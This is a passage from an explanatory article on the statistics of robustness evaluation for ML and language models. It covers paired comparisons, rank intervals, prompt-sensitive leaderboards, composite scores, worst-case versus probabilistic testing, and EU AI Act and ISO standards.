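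Hua and colleagues overstate their case when they conclude that prompts have little effect on correctness. Their human annotators found that the verdict changed between templates on 27% of questions, and average accuracies can hide such changes.

### Comparing models on the same perturbations

An evaluator can remove much of the chance variation by giving both models the same perturbed inputs and analysing the difference on each one. The variance of that difference is

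Var(X − Y) = Var(X) + Var(Y) − 2·Cov(X, Y)

The covariance is positive when both models tend to fail on the same inputs, which makes the difference between their scores vary less. In this invented example, model X gets 820 of 1,000 independent perturbed questions right and model Y gets 800, but the overlap between their errors varies.

| Analysis | Only X right | Only Y right | Standard error of the 2-point lead |
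| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unpaired | Not used | Not used | 1.75 points |
| Paired, similar errors | 40 | 20 | 0.77 points |
| Paired, different errors | 140 | 120 | 1.61 points |

If the models make similar mistakes, the lead is 2.6 standard errors and unlikely to be chance, but if they make different mistakes, it is 1.2 standard errors, which is weak evidence. The separate error bars for X and Y overlap in both cases, so readers cannot use them to tell whether the lead is reliable. If the 1,000 inputs are ten versions each of 100 questions, the evaluator should first average each model's scores over the versions of each question, because those versions are not independent.

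*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) reports that on HumanEval's 164 tasks, two models near 50% accuracy must differ by about 11 points for an unpaired comparison to be significant at the 5% level, and by about 8 points for a paired one. Combining pairing with averaging over many answers to each task reduces the required gap to between 2 and 4 points. A test of this size can therefore separate fairly similar models only if the evaluator uses both techniques.

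### Confidence sets for ranks

Ranking more than two models requires many comparisons at once. With 15 equally good models and 105 tests at the 5% level, about five tests would report a difference by chance. Evaluators can correct for this and then convert the results into a range of possible ranks. If b models are significantly better than a given model and w are significantly worse, its rank among M models lies between

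1 + b and M − w

For example, suppose X is one of five models. If one of the others is significantly better than X and two are significantly worse, X ranks second or third. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) uses the same range of possible ranks to certify a top group. A model is in the top three if its range ends at 3 or earlier, and not in the top three if its range starts at 4 or later.

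Holm's correction, a common choice, compares the smallest p-value with 0.05 divided by the number of tests, the next with 0.05 divided by one test fewer, and so on until a p-value exceeds its threshold. The tests can cover one model's comparisons, which gives a *marginal* range for that model, or all the comparisons, which gives *simultaneous* ranges that have at least a 95% chance of all being right. A reader who picks out the most striking line of a leaderboard needs simultaneous ranges. If the evaluator also checks the table after every new batch of data, ordinary ranges are wrong too often. *Rank Confidence Sequences* (2026) provides ranges that stay valid however often the evaluator checks.

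Pairwise tests between models or a bootstrap can estimate the range of ranks each model might hold. The bootstrap resamples the test items many times and records how each model's rank varies. In simulations for *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards* (Neuhof and Benjamini, 2026), when some models were tied, the ranges from pairwise tests contained the true ranks 98% of the time, compared with only 66% for the bootstrap ranges. The bootstrap reached 98% when all models differed.

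The width of a range also depends on what the evaluator counts as one observation. *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks* (Neuhof and Benjamini, 2026) ranked 15 models on 57 MMLU subjects, with 100 questions per subject and 100 prompt variants. The average difference between two models is the same in each row of the table, but its standard error varies.

| One observation | Number | Result |
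| --- | --- | --- |
| One answer | 570,000 | Every model has a single rank |
| Average for a prompt variant | 100 | Nearly the same |
| Average for a subject | 57 | Ranges overlap; three models could be fourth |

The narrow ranges in the first row apply only to this set of questions and prompts. Using prompt variants as the observations supports claims about new prompts on the same questions, and using subjects as the observations supports claims about new subjects. The ranges stayed narrow even with only 57 randomly chosen variants, so the choice of subjects affects this ranking more than the choice of prompts. An evaluator who reports only the variation between prompts could badly overstate how well the ranking will hold on other material.

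With 570,000 answers, even tiny differences become statistically significant. Neuhof and Benjamini suggest an indifference margin, such as two points, and count one model as better only if its lead is significantly larger than that margin.

### Rankings that depend on the length of the prompt

Avelar Menendez, Liu and Dai (2026), in *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification*, apply simultaneous ranges to human votes from Arena, a website where people compare two models' responses to the same prompt. The dataset has about 55,000 votes, and they analysed five older models. Each model i has a strength that depends on the prompt's length x in tokens:

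θᵢ(x) = aᵢ + bᵢx

P(j beats i) = e^θⱼ / (e^θᵢ + e^θⱼ)

After fitting the a's and b's, they compute simultaneous confidence intervals for all pairwise differences in strength at a given length. They count a pair's order as settled only if its interval excludes zero. The table shows the possible ranks at some lengths.

| Tokens | GPT-4-1106 | GPT-4-0613 | GPT-3.5 | Claude 2.1 | Vicuna 7B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
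| 14 to 87 | 1 | 2 | 3–4 | 3–4 | 5 |
| 131 to 239 | 1 | 2–3 | 3–5 | 3–5 | 2–5 |
| 470 to 973 | 1–3 | 1–5 | 2–5 | 2–5 | 1–5 |
| 1,127 or more | 1–5 | 1–5 | 1–5 | 1–5 | 1–5 |

Beyond about 1,127 tokens, the data cannot separate any two models, though this does not show that they are equally good on long prompts. Part of the uncertainty comes from the straight-line formula. As x grows, the intercepts (the a's) matter less, and the comparison depends more on whether the slopes differ. No pair of slopes differed significantly, so the ranges eventually had to widen to 1–5. A more flexible formula might give a different result.

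Long prompts also tend to ask for different things than short ones, so length is not strictly a perturbation. But the method would suit perturbations well. For example, if x were the number of typos in a prompt, it would show how many typos prompts can contain before the ranking becomes unreliable.

A second analysis, with ten newer models and about 140,000 votes, found a reversal that chance does not easily explain. Grok-4 ranked last on complex coding prompts and first on creative ones, and both 95% ranges contained only a single rank. The 95% level applies to each range separately, so the probability that both are right is at least 90%. A leaderboard that averages over all prompts would put Grok-4 between these positions, which would mislead people choosing a model for either kind of task.

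### Discarding inconsistent comparisons

Pairwise judgments don't always fit any ranking. A judge may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Huang, Sun and Yang (2026), in *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs*, use paraphrases to find and remove such inconsistencies:

1. Take the 80 questions of MT-Bench, a conversation benchmark with eight categories, and have GPT-5.2 write four paraphrases of each.
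2. For each of the 400 versions, have a judge compare the responses of 20 models in all 190 pairs.
3. Count the cycles of three or four models in each version's results, leaving out cycles that consist only of ties.
4. In each category, keep the 25 of 50 versions with the fewest cycles.
5. Fit one strength score per model to the remaining judgments and rank the models by it.

The researchers compared the resulting rankings with Arena's, using the distance (1 − ρ)/2, which is 0 for identical rankings and 1 for reversed ones. The table shows this distance averaged over the eight categories for two judges, GPT-5 and the smaller open model M-Prometheus-14B.

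| Versions used | GPT-5 | M-Prometheus |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Single prompt per question | 0.073 | 0.095 |
| All paraphrases | 0.068 | 0.083 |
| Half with the fewest cycles | 0.056 | 0.070 |

With GPT-5 as the judge, filtering improves the average Spearman correlation with Arena from 0.86 to 0.89. Almost all of this gain comes from extraction and writing. In the other six categories, improvements and losses nearly cancel out. The published confidence intervals are narrow, but they come from redrawing versions of the same ten questions per category, so they give little indication of how filtering would perform on new questions. Keeping 25 versions may also make the method look better than it is, because 25 is close to the number that agrees best with Arena. However, a selection rule that doesn't use Arena often chose similar numbers for GPT-5.

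Huang and colleagues also analyse a simplified case in which each judgment is right with a fixed probability above one half. In that case, recovering the true order by majority vote requires about half as many graphs if they are cycle-free than if they are unfiltered. But filtering out the graphs with cycles may discard more graphs than this saves.

Fewer cycles do not guarantee a more accurate ranking. As the researchers acknowledge, a judge that always prefers longer answers can be perfectly consistent. The filter also changes the perturbation rule, which is a drawback in a robustness test. It gives zero weight to wordings that produce confused results, although users may well write them. The method is better suited to estimating which model is generally stronger than to measuring how models cope with rewording.

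### Choosing the best prompt

*On the Stability of Prompt Ranking in Large Language Model Evaluation* shows how a ranking can be stable overall but unreliable at the top, although it ranks prompts for a fixed model rather than models. The researchers wrote 20 prompts for each of two tests, GSM8K and MMLU, and ran them on three open models with about 4 to 7 billion parameters. They repeated each ranking on five random subsets of 50, 100 or 200 questions, using the same subset for all 20 prompts.

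When Mistral 7B's prompts were ranked on subsets of 200 GSM8K questions, the rankings had an average Spearman correlation of 0.88, but only 20% of pairs of subsets had the same best prompt. For Qwen2.5 7B on MMLU, the correlation was 0.86 and only 10% of pairs had the same best prompt. The rankings reliably identified bad prompts, but the good prompts performed too similarly to tell apart. Models with similar scores are hard to rank for the same reason.

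The researchers propose choosing the prompt with the highest *lower confidence bound* instead of the highest mean:

LCB = mean score − z · (standard deviation) / √(number of subsets)

They set z to 1, chose a prompt on four subsets and measured its accuracy on the fifth. Choosing by the bound gave higher accuracy than choosing by the mean in six of the 18 combinations of model, test and subset size, lower accuracy in four and the same in eight. The average gain was 0.4 points, but it disappears without Qwen on 50 GSM8K questions, where accuracy rose from 22.8% to 31.2%. On GSM8K, the bound did worse than the mean in two combinations, although the paper describes it as consistently matching or improving on the mean.

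The results may be weak because the standard deviation includes variation in subset difficulty, which affects all the prompts. An evaluator could subtract each subset's average over the 20 prompts before computing the bound. The penalty would then apply only to prompts whose advantage over the others varies across subsets.

### Composite scores

A benchmark with several metrics often combines them into one number. In *PRBench*, Zhang and colleagues combine clean accuracy, accuracy under attack, accuracy under random noise, the gap between training and test performance, and training time. They rescale each metric m to run from 0 for the worst model to 1 for the best:

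(m − lowest m) / (highest m − lowest m)

They reverse the scale where lower is better, then add up the results with equal weights. Adversarial training methods came out on top.

This *min–max normalisation* makes a model's score depend on which other models are in the table. In an invented example with two equally weighted metrics, adding model D reverses the order of A and B:

| Model | Metric 1 | Metric 2 | Composite without D | Composite with D |
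| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 90 | 60 | 0.50 | 0.92 |
| B | 80 | 72 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| C | 70 | 60 | 0.00 | 0.42 |
| D | 70 | 0 | – | 0.00 |

Adding D changes how much B's lead over A on metric 2 counts, even though the raw scores of A and B stay the same. Without D, scores on metric 2 span 12 points, so B's 12-point lead covers the whole scale. With D, the span is 72 points, and the same lead covers only a sixth of it. C ranks last among the original three with or without D, because A and B are at least as good as C on both metrics. The normalisation can decide the order of two models only when each beats the other on one metric.

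With composite scores calculated from *PRBench*'s figures, the order of two methods can reverse when another model is added. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the training method KL-PGD has a clean accuracy of 87.55% and an accuracy under AutoAttack of 44.77%, while TRADES has 83.34% and 48.99%. If the composite combines only these two metrics and compares only the six versions of adversarial training, TRADES leads by 0.84 to 0.50. Adding the ordinarily trained model, with 94.85% and 0%, puts KL-PGD ahead by 0.78 to 0.72. Zhang and colleagues treat KL-PGD's competitive composite score as evidence for its way of generating perturbations, but that score can depend on which other methods they included.

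The gap between training and test performance causes a different problem. The ordinary model gets every attacked image wrong in both the training and test sets, so its gap under attack is zero, which is the best possible result in the composite.

An evaluator can keep scores from depending on which other models are included by fixing the ends of each scale in advance, for example at 0% and 100% accuracy. The weights then set an explicit trade-off, such as one point of clean accuracy for one point of accuracy under attack, which readers can accept or reject. Averaging each model's ranks on the separate metrics does not remove the dependence, because adding a model can still reverse the order of two others.

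### What public leaderboards report

Some public leaderboards report scores on perturbed inputs, but they use different metrics and aggregation rules. *PRBench*'s leaderboard reports accuracy under both random noise and attacks. RobustBench, which Jung and colleagues describe as a benchmark for adversarial robustness, tracks how well leading models withstand attacks. HELM scores each item by the model's worst result across versions of that item. These scores measure different properties, so a model's position on one leaderboard is weak evidence of its position on another.

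Other leaderboards give each model a single score under one prompt. MTEB, which ranks text-embedding models, lets contributors specify the prompts for their own models. *One prompt is not enough* (2026) tested how much this choice affects the ranking of six models. When one model had its best prompt and the others had their worst, any of the six could come first, including the one ranked last under default prompts. This is an upper limit on the effect, since contributors cannot choose their competitors' prompts. In the more realistic case, where only one contributor optimises and the others keep their defaults, one model rose from fifth to third.

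Neuhof and Benjamini note that leaderboards rarely show uncertainty about ranks, and that TabArena, a leaderboard for models that make predictions from tables of data, gives confidence intervals for its scores but not for its ranks. For a leaderboard like MTEB, a larger sample of test items would narrow such intervals but would not remove the advantage of a well-chosen prompt. Running every model on the same pool of prompts, fixed before contributors submit their models, would address that advantage more directly.

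## Which combination of choices fits which purpose?

One system may need several different robustness tests. A robustness guide by AESIA (2025), Spain's AI supervisory agency, uses the example of a program that detects false reports. People who file false reports may choose words that get past the program, while honest people make spelling mistakes. An office that has to buy one of two such programs wants to know which is better at the task. A regulator may insist that the program wrongly flags no more than one true report in 1,000. Each purpose calls for its own choices:

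| Purpose | Perturbation rule | Metric | Aggregation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Resisting an opponent | Everything the opponent can do, without probabilities | Whether the opponent gets what they want | Worst result a search finds for each item |
| Predicting failures in ordinary use | Changes as common as in real use | Errors, weighted by harm | Mean over perturbations and items |
| Comparing underlying ability | One broad pool of valid wordings for all models | Correctness | Mean over the pool, or the best wording |
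| Showing that a system meets a required failure rate | The conditions that the requirement names | Failure as the requirement defines it | Upper confidence bound on the mean |

### Resisting an opponent

When an opponent picks the perturbation, the evaluator needs a set of possible perturbations but not a distribution over them. A size limit often describes this set badly. Someone filing a false report can rewrite the whole text as long as it makes the same allegation, so a rule that allows changes to only 5% of the words would exclude most of their options. The metric should count only the outcome the opponent wants, in this case a false report that passes as true.

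How to combine the results for different reports depends on whether an opponent can choose which report to file. If each opponent has one particular report to get through, the right figure is the share of reports that withstand the search. If an opponent can invent many reports and file one that works, a single weak report is enough, so withstanding attacks on 99% of them offers little protection.

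Probabilities matter again when the opponent has to guess. If 2% of rewordings get a story through and the opponent gets no feedback, at least one of ten random attempts will succeed about 18% of the time, and at least one of a hundred about 87% of the time. An opponent who can see how close each attempt came will usually do better.

### Predicting failures in ordinary use

In AESIA's example, the evaluator makes new versions of each report by randomly changing 5% of the words, using a general Spanish vocabulary. Few people write like that, and some of the changes could alter what the report alleges. To predict failures, an evaluator should copy the spelling mistakes and missing punctuation of real reports, at the rates at which they occur. Brown and colleagues recommend perturbing the real situation where possible. For a speech system, a person would repeat the same phrase with different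 levels of background noise, instead of the evaluator adding noise to a recording.

The mix of test items also affects the overall error rate. AESIA's example uses equal numbers of true and false reports. Suppose the program misclassifies 2% of perturbed true reports and 20% of perturbed false ones. Its error rate is 11% on the balanced test, but would be only 2.9% if one in twenty reports in actual use were false. A balanced test is still a good way to measure the two rates separately. The evaluator should do this anyway, because AESIA considers it especially serious to dismiss a true report as false.

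With a realistic mix, the mean gives the expected number of errors, 29 per 1,000 reports. The mean is enough if every error does the same harm. If the staff can correct 30 errors a day but not 300, the office also needs a quantile over days to see how bad its worst days are.

### Comparing underlying ability

A single wording is a poor basis for comparing language models. *State of What Art?* (Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues, 2024) tested 20 models on 39 tasks with thousands of paraphrased instructions. Changing "excludes" to "lacks" lowered the accuracy of Flan-T5-large by an average of 28 points and raised that of the larger Flan-T5-XL by 46.

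They propose a different metric for each kind of user:

- *Maximum performance* (MaxP) is the accuracy under the model's best template. It suits a company that builds one application and can choose the template.
- *Average performance* (AvgP) is the mean over all templates. It suits developers who are presenting a new model.
- The *combined performance score* (CPS) is MaxP × (1 − (MaxP − AvgP)). It suits platforms that offer many tasks, such as a chatbot.

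On a rhyming task, Falcon 7B and Vicuna 13B ranked first by MaxP, both scoring 0.74, but their averages were only 0.17 and 0.15. Either could be a good choice for an application with a fixed template, but a poor one for people who write their own instructions.

MaxP comes closest to measuring underlying ability, because it doesn't penalise a model for templates that it handles badly. But the best template's score can also be inflated by luck. Mizrahi and colleagues ran each template on 100 test items, with an average of 240 templates per task in one benchmark. If all 240 had a true accuracy of 70% and independent errors, the best would score a little over 80%. Mizrahi and colleagues advise developers to check the chosen template on new items, and anyone who compares models by MaxP should do the same. For a general comparison, AvgP is safer, as long as all models are tested on the same templates.

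Another flaw of the CPS is that it can fall when a model improves. A model with an average accuracy of 0.20 and an accuracy of 0.60 under its best template has a CPS of 0.36. If its accuracy under that template rose to 0.90 and nothing else changed, the average over 240 templates would hardly move, but the CPS would fall to 0.27. The average and a low quantile would be more informative for a platform.

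Between 10% and 16% of the automatically generated paraphrases were faulty, but removing them barely changed the rankings on any of the three metrics. This is reassuring for averages and maximums, but not for worst cases.

### Showing that a system meets a required failure rate

A requirement such as "at most one true report in 1,000 wrongly flagged" determines the metric. It should also specify the conditions, because a program may meet it for typed reports but not for dictated ones. The evaluator then samples from those conditions and compares the upper confidence bound, not the estimate, with the limit. At 95% confidence, about 3,000 independent reports are enough if none is wrongly flagged, about 4,700 if one is, and about 6,300 if two are.

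The mean is the right aggregate here because the requirement limits the failure rate over all reports. Quantile accuracy would suit a requirement that each report be safe under nearly all of its perturbations.

AESIA advises providers to repeat the cycle of testing and improvement until the system meets the target. That makes sense during development, but it also gives a bad system many chances to pass. If a system that misses the requirement has a 5% chance of passing each independent test, it has a 40% chance of passing at least one of ten. The final test therefore needs fresh data, and providers should report how many tests came before it.

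### Worst-case or probabilistic evaluation?

Researchers disagree about which kind of evaluation should be the norm. The main argument for worst-case tests is that an attacker doesn't have to draw inputs from any distribution. Brown and colleagues also want worst-case tests where an attack is unlikely, because such tests can expose hidden weaknesses. Cao and colleagues reason similarly about chatbots. They consider it unrealistic to expect users to master writing prompts, so they regard a model's lowest score over equivalent wordings as a crucial measure.

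*Robustness of Neural Networks* accepts that worst-case requirements may make sense against some threats, but calls them too strong for ordinary use, where a failure on a highly unlikely input may be acceptable. It also considers the usual worst-case test too weak in one respect, since it covers only the neighbourhoods of the inputs that the evaluator happened to choose. Its alternative draws pairs of inputs x and x′ from the real distribution and requires

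Pr( ‖f(x′) − f(x)‖ ≤ k·‖x′ − x‖, given that ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ δ ) ≥ 1 − ε

When two real inputs are close together, their outputs must almost always differ by at most k times as much as the inputs do. This condition covers the whole distribution, but it is hard to test on photographs because two independently chosen photographs are practically never close pixel by pixel.

Zhang and colleagues add that many applications only need to keep the risk below an acceptable threshold, and a worst-case result does not measure how common failure is.

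Supporters of worst-case measures can argue that a probabilistic measure is only as good as the distribution it assumes, which is often a guess, and that rare failures become likely once a system has enough users. Supporters of probabilistic measures can respond that finding a hidden weakness adds little information when nearly every ordinary network has one, and that a worst-case search can't rank models if it reduces all their scores to zero.

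Much of this dispute disappears once the purpose is clear. If somebody gains from making the system fail, a low failure probability under random noise offers little reassurance. If nobody does, a worst-case search is more useful for finding faults to fix than for scoring. Evaluators often can't be sure that nobody will gain from a failure, so Brown and colleagues' advice to report both results is sensible. They recommend plotting performance against perturbation size, once for random and once for worst-case perturbations. They also prefer models that withstand larger perturbations, even if those models are somewhat less accurate on clean data, but that preference makes sense only if large perturbations occur in use.

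### A million chances to fail

The argument about rare failures rests on simple arithmetic. If a system fails with probability v on each use and the uses are independent, the chance of at least one failure in n uses is

1 − (1 − v)ⁿ ≈ 1 − e^(−nv)

For a failure rate of one in a million:

| Uses | Chance of at least one failure |
| --- | --- |
| 10,000 | 1% |
| 100,000 | 10% |
| 1 million | 63% |
| 10 million | 99.995% |

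The failure rate has to be at most about one in 100 million to keep the chance of any failure in a million uses below 1%. Showing this with 95% confidence by plain sampling would take about 300 million draws without a failure.

Failures in real use are often correlated. Suppose a fleet of cars reads a million road signs a day. On one day in 1,000 there is thick fog, and the classifier misreads one sign in 1,000. On all other days it makes no mistakes. It still averages one failure per million signs, or one per day, but the chance of any failure on a given day is 0.1%, compared with 63% if failures were independent, and a foggy day has around 1,000 failures. In general, shared conditions like fog make failure-free periods more likely and failures more clustered. The average harm stays the same if each failure does separate harm, but the correlated case is much worse if 1,000 simultaneous failures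 would overwhelm the emergency services.

Correlation also makes tests less informative. A test on ten days covers ten million signs, and if none fails, the usual formula puts the failure rate below one in three million. But ten days have a 99% chance of containing no fog. The evaluator would need about 3,000 days for a 95% chance of seeing a foggy day, so it is better to test in fog directly.

Inputs are most strongly correlated when an opponent chooses them. A wording that gets past a filter may have a one-in-a-million chance of being sampled, but once somebody finds it, everyone can copy it. That probability then doesn't indicate how often the filter will fail.

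### What standards and regulators require

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act, which AESIA's guide reprints, requires high-risk systems to achieve an "appropriate level" of robustness and to be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults. A separate paragraph covers deliberate attacks, requiring resilience against people who exploit a system's weaknesses, including with inputs designed to cause mistakes. But *Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) points out that the Act sets no parameters, metrics or thresholds for robustness. Providers must declare accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use, but the paragraph requiring this does not mention robustness.

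These duties do not apply to most high-risk systems yet. Mills (2026) reports in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* that an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in areas the Act lists as high-risk, and to August 2028 for others.

The Act leaves the details to European standards, and providers who follow them are presumed to comply with the law. In December 2025, AESIA expected the draft prEN 18229-2 to become the main standard for accuracy and robustness. Robustness now seems to be getting its own standard, since *AI trustworthiness framework*, a project page of the German standards institute DIN, lists a new part on robustness that began only on 4 August 2026. A separate cybersecurity draft covers inputs designed to cause mistakes, according to StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence*.

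The international series ISO/IEC 24029, on the robustness of neural networks, is further along. ISO (2023) covers mathematical proofs in Part 2. Part 3, on statistical methods, deals with sampled perturbations. ISO (2025) circulated it as a draft in December 2025, and by June 2026 voting on the draft had closed, but ISO still listed it as under development. The draft regulates the process much more than the content:

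| Choice | What the draft requires | What it leaves to the provider |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Perturbation rule | Specify the perturbations in advance, and test them singly where possible and in meaningful combinations | Which perturbations, how large and how probable |
| Metric | Use one that suits the task | Which one, and whether to count failures or measure the drop in performance |
| Aggregation | Compare each part of the intended domain with its own threshold | How to divide the domain, and how to combine scores within a part |
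| Threshold | Set and justify it before the assessment | Its value |

Comparing each part of the domain separately is valuable because it prevents good results in sunshine from making up for bad ones in fog. But it helps only if the provider treats fog as a separate part.

The draft's criteria for passing are weaker. One counts a system as robust if its performance drops by less than the threshold, so a system that guesses would pass. Another compares the measured failure rate with the threshold. If the threshold is 1% and the provider runs 20 tests, a system that fails 5% of the time has a 36% chance of passing with no failures. Comparing the upper confidence bound on the failure rate with the threshold would prevent this.

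Tamponi and colleagues want more specific standards for each field, with lists of relevant perturbations and a shared, regularly updated collection of good tests. They compare two studies of medical image classifiers, one that attacked a kidney cancer classifier with deliberately damaging perturbations and another that tested a tuberculosis classifier from China on American X-rays. The comparison shows that researchers test similar systems very differently, but not that they chose the right test for each, since a hospital might want both tests for both systems. Still, such lists would make it harder for a provider to leave out the perturbation its system handles worst.

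### A minimum report

As long as the law and the standards leave these choices to providers, readers can interpret a robustness score only if the evaluator publishes the choices with it. Each item in the table prevents a specific misreading.

| What to publish | What can go wrong without it |
| --- | --- |
| The perturbation rule, including the budget and the probability of each perturbation | Readers can't tell whether the score applies to their own mix of perturbations |
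| A check of how many perturbed items keep their correct answer | Spoiled questions count against models that did nothing wrong |
| Any training on similar perturbations | Familiarity with the test looks like general robustness |
| The metric, the clean accuracy and the treatment of items that the model gets wrong without perturbation | A model seems to be ahead only because the evaluator left out the items it got wrong from the start |
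| The aggregation rule, and whether it combines items or perturbations first | Readers mistake accuracy under the worst template for the share of questions answered correctly under every template |
| The number of items, perturbations per item and runs per perturbation | A model seems less reliable than another only because it had to answer more versions of each question |
| A confidence interval, and whether it reflects variation between answers, prompts, subjects or days | Ten million signs from ten clear days look like strong evidence about fog |
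| The result of a worst-case search, with its method and budget, or a statement that nobody ran one | Readers take a high score under random noise as protection against attackers |
| The pass mark, when the evaluator set it, and the number of earlier tests | A system passes by luck on the tenth attempt |
| The score on every perturbed input | Readers with a different purpose can't combine the scores in the way they need |

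If real attackers target the system, the evaluator may have good reason to withhold the inputs that made it fail. The evaluator can still publish the scores, because they show how often attacks succeed but not how to carry them out.
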